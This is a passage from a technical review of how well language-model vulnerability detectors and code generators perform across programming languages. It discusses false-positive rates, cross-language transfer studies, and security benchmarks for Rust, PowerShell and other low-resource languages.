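| Weak randomness (CWE-330) | 0.607 | 0.771 | 0.244 |
| Insecure cookie (CWE-614) | 0.000 | 0.806 | 0.387 |
| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 0.970 | 0.933 | 0.526 |
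| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 0.991 | 0.935 | 0.797 |
| Command injection (CWE-78) | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.888 |
| Weak encryption (CWE-327) | 0.534 | 0.603 | 0.707 |

Chen and colleagues see a pattern in where trees reduce false alarms. Weak randomness in Java often depends on a single name, because the class `Random` is predictable and `SecureRandom` isn't. If the model responds to such names in their usual textual setting, trees should disrupt that response, and false alarms did fall steeply. Command injection, where a program runs a command containing an attacker's input, depends more on the structure of a call. Trees preserve that structure, and most of the false alarms remained. The clearest example is weak randomness in Python, where the false positive rate rose from 0.052 before training to 0.562 after it, then returned to 0.052 with trees.

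For weak encryption, false alarms rose instead, entirely because of 40 safe programs that use AES in GCM mode, a strong form of encryption. The text-trained model wrongly flagged four of these programs when given them as text and 19 when given them as trees. The trees evidently disrupted some textual cues that had helped the model, as well as the misleading ones.

Other details fit the explanation less well. The small training set contained only six samples of weak randomness, which is very few to memorize cues from. Juliet's C code has no samples for three of the five types whose false alarms fell the most (insecure cookies, cross-site scripting and XPath injection). For insecure cookies, training raised recall from 0.083 to 0.972 and the false positive rate from 0 to 0.806. Chen and colleagues accept that the model can't have learned anything about cookies from C, and suggest that training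 made it generally more likely to label code vulnerable.

Neither the overlap in vocabulary between languages nor the share of a program's words that survive in its tree explained more than about 4% of the variation in which types respond to the switch. The researchers conclude that the cues are broader patterns than individual names. That may be true, but it is hard to test for patterns that nobody can identify.

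### Surface cues or something else

Studies within a single language give good support to the idea that detectors rely on surface cues. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple counts, such as the number of loops, local variables and memory allocations in a function. On PrimeVul, a large dataset of real C and C++ functions, it reached an F1 of 0.203, compared with 0.207 for the best language model. When they edited a function to change one of these counts, the models' predictions tended to shift with it. *UntrustVul* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which researchers inspected detectors' decisions by hand and found that they relied on variable names, keywords and punctuation. But loops and local variables exist in almost every language, so cues like these would not explain why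 a detector does worse outside C.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about four in five of the trained Qwen model's false alarms on Java were already there before training. The untrained model raised 1,011 false alarms, and 93.1% of them, or about 941, remained after training on the small set of 3,100 C samples from Juliet. The training removed about 70 false alarms and added about 200 new ones, for a total of 1,147.

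The biggest gap is the lack of a test on C, without which it is impossible to say how much of the false positive rate comes from the change of language. In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a substitute. They fine-tuned the same two models, along with three others, on real C and C++ functions and tested them on other real functions in those languages. They trained each model in two ways, using as safe examples either repaired versions of the vulnerable functions or unrelated safe functions from the same projects. The table shows the percentage of safe functions that the models wrongly flagged.

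| Safe functions in training | Safe functions in the test | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 23 | 24 |
| Unrelated | Repaired | 94 | 94 |
| Repaired | Repaired | 62 | 68 |
| Repaired | Unrelated | 75 | 83 |

These detectors were trained and tested only on C and C++, yet in one condition they flagged 94% of the safe code. The false positive rate depended on how closely the safe code resembled vulnerable code and whether the model had trained on safe code of the same kind. Chen and colleagues trained their models on Juliet's matched pairs of flawed and repaired functions, then tested them on OWASP's decoys, which are safe but designed to look unsafe. Under those conditions, a false positive rate of 0.866 would not be surprising even if the decoys were in C. The two studies used different data, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of language, but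 it suggests that language explains less of the false positive rate than it would otherwise appear to. Testing the trained models on unseen C functions, including decoys like OWASP's, would largely settle the question.

Huang and colleagues also tried training the models to explain their reasoning before they answered. Among the models trained on unrelated functions, Qwen then flagged 60% of the repaired functions and Llama 65%. As with the syntax trees, there were fewer false alarms, but recall also fell, from 97% to 63% for Qwen and 69% for Llama.

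Juliet's artificial code may also contribute to the false alarms. *GraftyVul* (2026) points out that template-based suites like Juliet tend to lack the variety and realism of real software. A model trained on tens of thousands of variations on the same flaws may memorize the habits of Juliet's template writers, which differ from those of C programmers. The increase from 0.866 to 1.000 with the larger training set is consistent with either kind of memorization. More realistic data might help, although Huang and colleagues' detectors trained on real code and still flagged most repaired functions.

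Model size probably affects false alarms too. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six much stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on a mix of C, Java and Python functions. Without special training, the models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe functions. Dahiya and colleagues have a reason to stress these failures, since their company's own detector came out best. Even so, the rates are far below the 76% and 99% of the untrained 8B models, though on a different test. On the OWASP Java benchmark itself, *ZeroFalse* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.912 for larger models, which had the easier job of judging warnings that a static analyzer had already raised and explained.

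According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), even large general-purpose models rarely judge both the vulnerable version of a PrimeVul function and its closely similar repaired version correctly. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex also flags harmless code when it searches whole projects. However, detectors can still perform well in a new language. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.870 on Java for a reasoning detector that was not trained on Java, and *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) reports 0.78 for one that moved from C++ to Java using both text and trees in a format shared between languages.

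Surface cues therefore plausibly explain some of the false alarms. There is good evidence that fine-tuning on Juliet made Qwen flag safe Java and Python code more often, and that the increase depends on the form of the code. The evidence that the cues are specific to C is much weaker. Chen and colleagues argue for this mainly on the grounds that the false positive rate with trees was almost the same in Java (0.583) and Python (0.554), whereas a mismatch with the target language would have affected two such different languages differently. But the test sets share ten types of flaw in different proportions, so the closeness could be partly a coincidence. The published rates imply that weak randomness alone accounts for about half of the drop in Python. Java and Python are also among the languages that models handle best, so similar results in them are weak evidence about languages that models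 handle less well.

### Haskell and Bash

Chen and colleagues tested no low-resource language, and their explanation doesn't clearly predict the result for one. If names and idioms from C trigger the false alarms, Haskell should trigger few of them because it looks so little like C. The false positive rate would then be close to what it was before training, which nobody has measured here. That rate could be very high, since the untrained Qwen model flagged nearly everything when it received Java as trees, an unfamiliar form. After training on C text, the same form made the model flag less. Because unfamiliar code raised the rate in one case and lowered it in the other, even the direction of the effect in Haskell is uncertain.

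Bash is more concerning. Command injection produced some of the most persistent false alarms in Java, with a rate of 0.992 on text and 0.888 on trees. Shell scripts mostly run other programs, so a detector that reacts to any command built from a variable could flag almost every useful script. It might also miss flaws that C doesn't have, such as an unquoted variable that the shell splits into several arguments. Both predictions are guesses by analogy, but a few hundred ordinary, safe scripts would be enough to test the first.

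The tree-based filter would be hard to apply to Bash or Haskell. Semgrep barely supports Bash and doesn't support Haskell, and even in Python its converter failed on a tenth of the programs. Other parsers could produce trees, but in a different format, and the filter's benefit depended on the specific combination of training and tree format.

In any language, a detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.667 on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe scripts. If a vendor reported an F1 of 0.67 on such a set in Bash and left out the false positive rate, the buyer would have no reason to think the detector worked.

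## Vulnerability detection measured across languages

Chen and colleagues' results don't show how much worse a detector performs when the language changes, but other researchers have measured the same detector in several languages. These measurements cover C, C++, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript and Python reasonably well, but include only a few small tests in Rust, very little in Kotlin and Swift, and nothing in Haskell, Bash or Perl.

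### One detector in seven languages

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*, Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) started from a collection of fixes for 4,466 known vulnerabilities. They labelled each function vulnerable before its fix and safe after it. They deleted comments, which could give away the answer, and dropped functions too long for the smaller models. This left 20,165 functions, about half of them vulnerable. They used 80% of each language's functions for training and 10% for testing.

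The best model was OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024 version), which Shu and colleagues fine-tuned on all seven languages together. With each test function, they also showed it the three most similar functions from the training set and their labels. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% without fine-tuning or examples, which is no better than guessing. The table compares it with CodeT5+, a much smaller model fine-tuned on the same data.

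| Language | Training functions | Test functions | GPT-4o accuracy | CodeT5+ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 4,374 | 548 | 0.6642 | 0.7062 |
| Python | 2,625 | 329 | 0.6626 | 0.5623 |
| Java | 2,587 | 325 | 0.7169 | 0.6031 |
| C | 2,444 | 307 | 0.7557 | 0.5081 |
| Go | 2,323 | 292 | 0.8082 | 0.6062 |
| C++ | 1,432 | 181 | 0.7901 | 0.5249 |
| C# | 341 | 44 | 0.7273 | 0.6136 |

GPT-4o did worst in Python and JavaScript, even though JavaScript had the most labelled training functions and Python the second most. C# had the fewest. The rank correlation between the number of training functions and accuracy is −0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.14 for CodeT5+, though neither figure is reliable with only seven languages. General proficiency in a language doesn't explain the order either, since models are probably most proficient in Python.

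Extra data may still help, despite these results. The flaws and projects differ between languages, so Python's test functions may be harder to judge than Go's. Because training combined all the languages, detection in C# may also have benefited from the other 15,785 functions. A better test would train several detectors on different amounts of Go code and try them all on the same Go functions. With only 44 test functions in C#, the true accuracy for that language could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.86.

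The order of the languages also changes with the task. In another test, Shu and colleagues gave the models only vulnerable functions and asked them to identify the vulnerable lines. GPT-4o's F1 was highest in JavaScript (0.78) and lowest in C# (0.43), the languages with the most and the fewest training examples. This is consistent with more data helping, but the C# test had only 13 functions.

GPT-4o's accuracy of 72% may be too high because Shu and colleagues assigned functions to training and test sets at random within each language. If this separated the two versions of a function, about four in five test functions would have a near-identical partner in the training set, usually with the opposite label. The search for similar examples would often have found that partner, and a capable model could have inferred the answer from it. In models without fine-tuning, adding examples lowered accuracy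 from 48% to 36% for GPT-3.5 and from 50% to 39% for DeepSeek-Coder. These results are well below chance, which is consistent with the models copying the partner's label. Fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 59% without examples, which may be closer to its real ability.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, CodeT5+ had a high false-positive rate that was not apparent from its F1 score. Its F1 was 0.708, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.707, but it flagged 75% of the safe functions as vulnerable, compared with 23% for GPT-4o.

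### Shared and language-specific parameters

A vulnerability detector for several languages has to learn both the patterns their flaws share and those specific to each language. *MULVULN* (Nguyen, Nepal and colleagues, 2025) uses separate parameters for the two. The shared parameters are those of CodeT5, the small model from Baltaji and colleagues' transfer tests. The language-specific parameters are a pool of seven small sets, one for each language in Shu and colleagues' data.

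CodeT5 first turns each fragment of code into a vector, which is a list of numbers. MulVuln puts five extra vectors from the pool in front of them, so that CodeT5 processes the code and the language-specific information together. To choose a set, it computes a query vector *q* from the function and compares it with a key *k* attached to each set:

chosen set = the *i* for which similarity(*q*, *k*ᵢ) is highest

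Training adjusts everything at once to minimize the classification error minus λ × similarity(*q*, *k*ᵢ), where *k*ᵢ is the chosen key. The second term pulls each key towards the functions that use it, and λ controls how strongly. In one version, the model selects the set during both training and testing. In the other, each language is assigned its own set during training, but the model selects the set during testing.

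Nguyen and colleagues used the same data split as Shu and colleagues, so the results are directly comparable. The table gives percentages, and the MulVuln figures are for the version that forces the choice during training.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100.0 | 50.3 | 66.9 |
| CodeT5 | 93.4 | 55.2 | 69.4 |
| CodeT5+ | 95.3 | 56.3 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with examples | 67.2 | 74.5 | 70.7 |
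| MulVuln, built on CodeT5 | 97.0 | 57.5 | 72.2 |
| MulVuln, built on CodeT5+ | 99.3 | 55.5 | 71.2 |

The language-specific parameters added 2.8 points of F1 to CodeT5 but only 0.4 to CodeT5+. Even the best version scored only about five points higher than a detector that flags everything. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged about 72% of the safe functions and was right about 62% of the time. For command injection, it found all five vulnerable functions in the test but also flagged nine of the ten safe ones.

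It is also unclear whether the extra parameters store knowledge about particular languages. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the query is the vector of a marker at the start of the function, taken before CodeT5 combines it with the rest of the code. At that stage the marker's vector would normally be the same for every function, so the model would select the same set for C as for Python. The actual program may differ from this description, but if it doesn't, the gain must come from something other than language-specific knowledge, such as having a few more parameters to adjust.

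The pool has no set for a language outside the training data. Given a Bash script, MulVuln would have to use a set it learned from one of the seven training languages.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Most fine-tuned detectors give a verdict immediately. *VulnLLM-R*, from December 2025, describes a model with seven billion parameters that writes out an analysis of the program first. Its developers wanted to discourage it from relying on surface cues. They trained it on C, C++ and Python in four steps:

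1. Two larger open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each analyzed every training program eight times. The developers kept the shortest analysis that reached the right answer.
2. When every attempt failed, the developers gave the larger models written advice about that type of flaw and asked again. They wrote 73 pieces of advice on 19 CWE types, which yielded about 30% more usable examples.
3. The small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned to reproduce the successful analyses. The developers removed the advice from its training examples, since it wouldn't have any when in use.
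4. DeepSeek-R1 shortened the analyses, and the small model trained on the shorter versions.

The developers also trained two simpler versions for comparison. The table gives F1 scores. "New types" are CWE types that were missing from that language's security training.

| Training | Python, all | Python, new types | C, all | C, new types | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected and shortened analyses | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.737 | 0.776 | 0.870 |
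| Unselected analyses | 0.675 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.359 | 0.690 |
| Verdicts only | 0.797 | 0.497 | 0.784 | 0.683 | 0.727 |

The full version scored 0.870 on Java, which was absent from the security training, compared with 0.727 for the version without reasoning. The full version also did better on new types of flaws. But the version without reasoning scored higher on the full Python and C tests, so reasoning seems to help mainly with unfamiliar material. Reasoning alone wasn't enough, because the model trained on unselected analyses did worse on Java than the one trained only on verdicts. Much of the improvement therefore came from selecting correct analyses and shortening them.

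The security training included no Java, but Qwen had almost certainly seen a great deal of it in pre-training, since Java is one of the most common languages in public code. The result shows that a model can apply security training to a language it already reads well, but not that the same would happen in a language it reads badly.

The Java test was also relatively easy. It came from Juliet, as did some of the C and C++ training data, so the model had already trained on programs in a similar style. It scored higher on Java than on Python or C, the languages it had trained on. To measure how much performance the model lost by not training on Java, the developers would need to train a similar model on Java and run it on the same test. They later trained a version on real Java projects to teach it to look up other parts of a program, so that version's results don't measure transfer to an unseen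 language.

### A common syntax tree

Another approach is to make code from different languages more alike before it reaches the detector. *Verify Before You Fix*, from April 2026, describes a system that converts Java, Python and C++ into a common kind of syntax tree, reducing more than 200 language-specific node types to 47 shared ones. For example, function definitions in all three languages become the same kind of node.

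One part of the detector analyzes the tree, and another, based on the small code model Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, analyzes the original text. The detector then combines the two results with weights that add up to one, and it can give more weight to structure or to text depending on the program.

The dataset has 40,000 files in each language, half of them vulnerable, and about a fifth of the files are AI-generated. The detector's F1 was between 0.884 and 0.911 when it was trained and tested on the same language. The table shows the results of training it on one language and testing it on another.

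| Training and test languages | F1, structure only | F1, text only | F1, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to Python | 0.552 | 0.682 | 0.744 |
| Java to C++ | 0.529 | 0.702 | 0.769 |
| Python to Java | 0.573 | 0.689 | 0.753 |
| Python to C++ | 0.547 | 0.698 | 0.772 |
| C++ to Java | 0.520 | 0.713 | 0.782 |
| C++ to Python | 0.535 | 0.704 | 0.759 |
| Average | 0.543 | 0.698 | 0.763 |

Changing languages therefore lowers the detector's score by roughly 0.10 to 0.17, but the detector remains useful. The paper's abstract gives a slightly higher maximum F1 of 80.12%, but the results table lists that figure as an accuracy.

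The table in *Verify Before You Fix* doesn't support the paper's claim that the common tree is the main reason detection transfers. Structure alone did worst in all six pairs, with an average F1 below the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging everything. Text alone did much better, and adding structure to it raised the average by only 0.065. Most of what transferred must have come through the text, which the language model could process because it had already been trained on all three languages.

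The claim is based on another experiment, in which the researchers replaced the common trees with language-specific ones. The average F1 across languages fell by 23.42%, to about 0.58 if the fall is relative or 0.53 if it is in percentage points. Either way, the detector did worse with language-specific trees than with no trees at all. A likely explanation is that it had learned to rely on one language's trees and then misinterpreted another's. A common format avoids that problem and adds a modest benefit, but this doesn't make structure the main source of the transfer.

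The researchers think they could add more languages, because their parsing tool has grammars for more than 40. A grammar would supply the syntax trees, but checking the results would also require labelled vulnerabilities. Java, Python and C++ programs are also all built largely from assignments, loops and function calls. Haskell has no ordinary loops, and much of a shell script consists of calls to other programs, so both would probably fit the shared categories less well.

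### Rust, Swift and Kotlin

In *Software Vulnerability Prediction in Low-Resource Languages*, Le, Babar and Thai (2024) made an early attempt to measure detection in languages with few security labels. They used the *CVEfixes* tools to collect functions that security fixes had changed, and fine-tuned CodeBERT, a small code model, separately for each language. In each of ten rounds, they used 60% of the functions for training, 20% to choose settings and 20% for testing. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

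| Language | Projects | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions | Vulnerable functions per test | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 4 | 20 | 98 | about 4 | 0.29 |
| Swift | 7 | 36 | 449 | about 7 | 0.14 |
| Rust | 19 | 90 | 1,109 | about 18 | 0.14 |

In a test with four vulnerable Kotlin functions, each one the detector misses lowers recall by 25 percentage points. If it finds three of the four, its true recall could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Averaging ten rounds reduces the effect of chance in any single split, but every round splits the same 20 functions from the same four projects. The sample is this small even though Kotlin is not a rare language.

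Le and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.35 in the scarce languages, compared with more than 0.9 for the same kind of detector in C and C++. GPT-3.5 improved on CodeBERT by up to 34%, which still left a large gap. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to scarce data, which is probably part of the explanation, but the C and C++ score came from a different dataset and is a poor point of comparison. In Shu and colleagues' tests, CodeBERT's accuracy was only about 50% in C and C++. *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions. CodeBERT was right 49.8% of the time after fine-tuning on the full PrimeVul training set, and it flagged every function after fine-tuning on pairs. Because results within C and C++ range from an F1 above 0.9 to accuracy no better than chance, they give little idea of how much performance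 drops in a new language.

Tang and colleagues' own method depends less on labelled examples. It gives a general-purpose model the code along with descriptions of the code's structure, its apparent purpose and the CWE entries that seem relevant. They report that the method generalizes to a small, unbalanced Kotlin dataset. It could suit low-resource languages because CWE entries are available for any language, but it needs a parser for each one.

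Rust has larger tests, but they are still small. In *HALURust*, Luo, De La Rosa and colleagues (2025) point out that Le and colleagues' 90 vulnerable Rust functions come from only 31 CVE records, so many of the functions share a vulnerability. Luo and colleagues assembled 81 vulnerabilities from 54 programs. For each vulnerability, they treated all the functions involved as one sample and the repaired versions as another.

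Their method uses models' tendency to invent problems. They told several models that every code sample was vulnerable and asked for a report on the flaw. The reports on vulnerable code described real flaws, while those on repaired code described imaginary ones. They then fine-tuned a different model, Gemma-7b, to tell the two kinds of report apart. It reached an F1 of 0.773, about 20% better than fine-tuning on the code itself, but its accuracy fell to about 65% on types of flaws missing from its training.

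#### Newer models in Rust

The benchmark *RUSTMIZAN* (July 2026) tests newer models under more realistic conditions. It contains 42 real memory-safety vulnerabilities in 173 programs, 95 vulnerable and 78 repaired. Many of the vulnerabilities appear in programs of several sizes, from a complete software package down to a single function with the code it needs to compile. The models worked as agents that could read files, run commands and compile the program before answering. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns concern the exact lines at fault.

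| Model | Accuracy | F1 for vulnerable lines | Found at least one vulnerable line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7 | 23.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2 | 17.5 | 46.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 23.1 | 36.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.1 | 20.2 | 43.2 |
| Always answering "vulnerable" | 54.9 | – | – |

Qwen judged only two more programs correctly than a detector that always answers "vulnerable", Gemini only four more, and Claude 17 more. These differences are less certain than they would be with 173 unrelated programs, because the 173 programs tested are versions of the same 42 vulnerabilities. Some correct verdicts were probably reached for the wrong reason, since the models often failed to identify any of the faulty lines.

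Scarce Rust data may not be the main cause of the low scores. The benchmark includes no matching test in C, and leading models also struggle to tell vulnerable C functions from their repaired versions. The amount of surrounding code matters. Claude's F1 for vulnerable lines was 17.9% in complete packages but 39.4% in single functions, though the two groups contain somewhat different vulnerabilities. Misleading comments and names lowered the four models' average F1 from 21.0% to 15.4%, so surface cues still influence models that can compile and run the code. A stronger model, Claude Opus, reached about 40% on the vulnerable programs alone, compared with 24–30% for the other four, so part of the problem may disappear as models improve.

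### Haskell, Bash and Perl

The evidence for Haskell, Bash and Perl is only indirect. The successful transfers to Java, Python and C++ suggest that a detector doesn't always need security labels in the language it examines. But models read those three languages well, and the languages share many types of flaws. Models probably read Bash well too, but many of its flaws come from how the shell handles text and runs commands. Models read Haskell less well.

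A direct test would need only about 100 vulnerable scripts to measure recall to within ten percentage points, and a similar number of safe ones to do the same for the false positive rate. Public records are unlikely to supply enough vulnerable scripts quickly. Le and colleagues' collection has barely enough vulnerable Rust functions for such a test, which would leave none for training. Where a suitable analyzer exists, its labels could make up part of the shortfall, as they did for PowerShell.

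## The security of generated code in PowerShell, Bash, Haskell and hardware languages

Researchers often use a static analyzer to assess the security of model-written code, because reading thousands of programs by hand takes too long. The scores depend on which languages the analyzer covers and what it counts as insecure. The first PowerShell benchmark relies on an analyzer that flags a lot of untidy code as a problem. The evidence for hardware languages is better and includes a benchmark that runs attacks on simulated designs. Bash and Haskell appear to have no security benchmark.

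### What the analyzers cover and what they miss

GitHub's and Semgrep's lists of supported languages omit PowerShell, Batch, Haskell and hardware languages. Partial workarounds exist. Semgrep has a generic mode that searches for patterns in any text file. *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes using it to find commands that turn off the check on a remote server's identity, whether they appear in a shell script, a configuration file or documentation. But generic mode doesn't parse code, so it also flags matching lines in comments. Microsoft has its own version of CodeQL, and the proposed changes listed in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / microsoft/codeql issues and pull requests* include PowerShell queries for SQL injection and for data that passes through environment variables. GitHub's advertised language support doesn't include these queries.

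The dedicated analyzers for scripting languages mainly check code quality. Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer* describes a tool that checks PowerShell code against best-practice rules. Microsoft's *PSScriptAnalyzer Rules* gives the same severity, "Warning", to the rules on global variables, line length and the alignment of assignments, although the last two are off by default. For Bash, the usual tool is ShellCheck, which looks for mistakes that make scripts fragile, such as unquoted variables. Some of these mistakes are also security flaws, but a script can pass ShellCheck and still keep a password in a plain-text file. Haskell programmers have HLint, which mainly suggests simpler or more idiomatic code, and a community database of security advisories about published packages. The database can warn a team about a vulnerable library, but it doesn't cover newly written programs.

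Even in a well-supported language, an analyzer can miss most flaws. Each task in SecurityEval, a set of Python tasks, is designed to provoke a particular weakness. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that in SecurityEval's own evaluation of programs by GitHub's Copilot, CodeQL found the intended weakness in 18.46% of the programs and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. CodeQL therefore missed about three-quarters of the flaws that people found. The detector built for the benchmark CyberSecEval does better, finding 79% of the flaws that people had labelled.

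Undercounting flaws makes comparisons between languages especially unreliable. Semgrep covers Python far more thoroughly than Bash, so scanning the same insecure program in both languages would probably find more flaws in the Python version. The model that wrote both versions would then appear to write safer code in Bash.

### The same weakness in different languages

Running an attack on a program avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on a list of rules. Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. Each task has one set of tests for whether the program works and another that feeds it a malicious input. The prompts describe a job with a security risk but never mention security. The researchers collected 100 answers to each task from each of 32 models, released by seven companies between 2024 and 2026, for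 a total of 380,800 programs.

Newer models wrote more programs that were both working and secure, but every company's newest model still wrote many working programs that did not withstand the attack. These made up 13% of all programs for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30% for GPT-4o two years earlier. For Gemini 3.1 Pro they made up 28%, barely changed from Gemini 1.5 Pro, because the share of programs that worked rose from 69% to 94% and the share that were both working and secure rose by about the same amount.

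Santos de Moura and colleagues compared languages by the share of working programs that failed the attack. C was the riskiest of the five languages for 27 of the 32 models, followed on average by Go, C++, JavaScript and Python. C is among the languages with the most public code, so plentiful training data evidently doesn't guarantee secure programs.

The differences were much larger for individual weaknesses. Programs that check the signature on a login token were vulnerable to attack in 73% of cases in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. Most of the insecure programs accepted several signature algorithms instead of requiring one. Python's library won't decode a token unless the programmer names the algorithm, so the models almost always named it. But when loading structured data from an untrusted source, Python programs failed in 80% of cases, mostly because they used an unsafe loader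 that the task's template had imported. JavaScript programs never failed, because the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

Santos de Moura and colleagues conclude that models take the shortest path that the language or prompt offers, whether or not it is secure. Many of the weaknesses appear in only one or two tasks, so the exact percentages may not generalize, but the explanation fits the programs they inspected by hand. It also suggests looking for insecure shortcuts in scarce languages. For example, a model may write insecure Bash because leaving out the quotation marks is the shortest way to use a variable, even if it has seen millions of shell scripts. The benchmark includes no shell scripts, so this is a prediction by analogy.

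The closest test of everyday administration scripts also used Python. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports vulnerabilities in every automation script that three AI platforms wrote. Claude Code reviewed the scripts, but a reviewer that flags everything would give the same result, so this result is hard to interpret without a comparison set of safe scripts.

### PowerShell

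Zhang and colleagues built their PowerShell benchmark, SecGenEval-PS, from public scripts in The Stack. They ran PSScriptAnalyzer on 100,000 of them and called a script insecure if it triggered at least one Warning or Error rule. About 47% were insecure by this definition, roughly half triggered nothing above the lowest, informational level, and the rest couldn't be parsed.

The benchmark has three tasks:

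- **Writing:** the model writes a script from a description. There are 50 descriptions that test whether the script works and 83 that could tempt a model into an unsafe practice, such as weak encryption.
- **Auditing:** the model receives one of 400 existing scripts and lists the rules it breaks and the lines responsible.
- **Repair:** the model rewrites the same 400 scripts so that PSScriptAnalyzer no longer raises a Warning or Error.

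Testing whether PowerShell scripts work was difficult. Only 50 of the 1,200 scripts that Zhang and colleagues inspected ran without needing a missing module, special privileges or some other feature of the original author's computer. They used these 50 as the functional tests, so the tests probably represent simpler and more self-contained jobs than most administrators face.

#### Writing scripts

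The table shows the percentage of scripts that worked and the percentage that triggered no Warning or Error.

| Model | Worked | Passed the security check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 34 |
| o3-mini | 46 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2 | 0 |

About two-thirds of the scripts by the two OpenAI models failed the security check, and the difference between the models is too small to show which one writes safer scripts. Every percentage in the table is a multiple of two, which suggests that Zhang and colleagues scored 50 scripts per model on security instead of all 83. If so, GPT-4o passed on 17 scripts and o3-mini on 15, and GPT-4o's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 48%.

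The two columns come from different sets of descriptions, so they don't show how many scripts were both working and secure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) criticizes such separate scoring, which is common in research on secure code. Qwen2.5-7B matches GPT-4o on security but writes working scripts only about half as often, and many of its secure scripts could do nothing useful.

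GPT-4o's 34% pass rate is below the roughly 50% for public scripts on the same check. The comparison is unfair to the model because the descriptions were designed to invite unsafe practices. Zhang and colleagues also instructed the models to write long, detailed scripts with several functions. A single warning fails a script, so longer scripts fail more often even if each line is as good.

#### Auditing and repairing scripts

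In the audit, the models received a script alone, with a list of rule names, or with the rules' official documentation. The first column of figures gives the percentage of scripts that the model correctly classified as secure or insecure. The other columns give the F1 score for naming the broken rules, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Secure or insecure, script alone | Rules, script alone | Rules, with names | Rules, with documentation |
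|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini | 41.0 | 10.8 | 60.8 | 68.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

The rule names alone raised o3-mini's F1 from 10.8 to 60.8, and the documentation raised it to 68.6. The instructions in the appendix describe these two conditions in the opposite order, so the last two columns may be swapped. Locating the problem lines was harder. Even with documentation, GPT-4o's F1 was 6.7 and o3-mini's was 37.9.

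Qwen2.5-Coder-7B has a perfect score in the first column, although it didn't correctly identify any rules. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues kept only insecure scripts for the audit, so a model that calls every script insecure is always right, just as the C-trained detector that flagged every Java program had perfect recall. Without secure scripts, the test can't measure how often a model wrongly flags secure code.

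The extra information helped more with some kinds of rules than with others. Zhang and colleagues distinguish rules triggered by a particular word, rules triggered by something missing, and rules that require following the meaning of the script across several lines. The table shows how often GPT-4o detected violations of five rules, in percent.

| Rule | What triggers it | Script alone | With names | With documentation |
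|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the Write-Host command | A word | 79.3 | 100.0 | 97.2 |
| Avoid older Windows management commands | A word | 0.0 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| Let users preview or confirm system changes | Something missing | 3.0 | 47.0 | 21.2 |
| Remove unused parameters | Meaning across lines | 0.0 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Process piped data item by item | Meaning across lines | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.8 |

GPT-4o never reported the older management commands until it received the rules, and then it found nearly all of them. It could recognize the commands but lacked the information that PSScriptAnalyzer flags them. Neither the rule names nor the documentation helped much with unused parameters, which the model has to find by checking that nothing later in the script uses them. The models sometimes did worse with the documentation than with the names alone, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that long descriptions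 led them to interpret the rules too broadly.

In the repair task, GPT-4o fixed 29.5% of the scripts without PSScriptAnalyzer's report and 80.0% with it. For o3-mini, the report raised the rate from 35.6% to 61.7%. The smaller models gained much less, with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rising from 11.8% to 22.2%. The task checks only whether the warnings are gone, so deleting the entire script would count as a repair.

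#### What counts as insecure

The benchmark's biggest weakness is its definition of security. Rules about style and readability account for 66.4% of all violations, and rules about credentials and other secrets for 3.2%. The style rules cover commands that print to the screen, abbreviated command names, plural nouns and unusual verbs. A function called "Get-Users" can make a script count as insecure, because the PowerShell convention is to use a singular noun, as in "Get-User".

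The problem looks slightly smaller when counted by scripts instead of violations. Of the 400 scripts in the audit, 176 used the discouraged printing command, while at most 49 broke one of the listed rules on credentials and secrets. Other rules in the six categories could also matter for security, such as the one about confirming changes, but many mainly affect maintenance.

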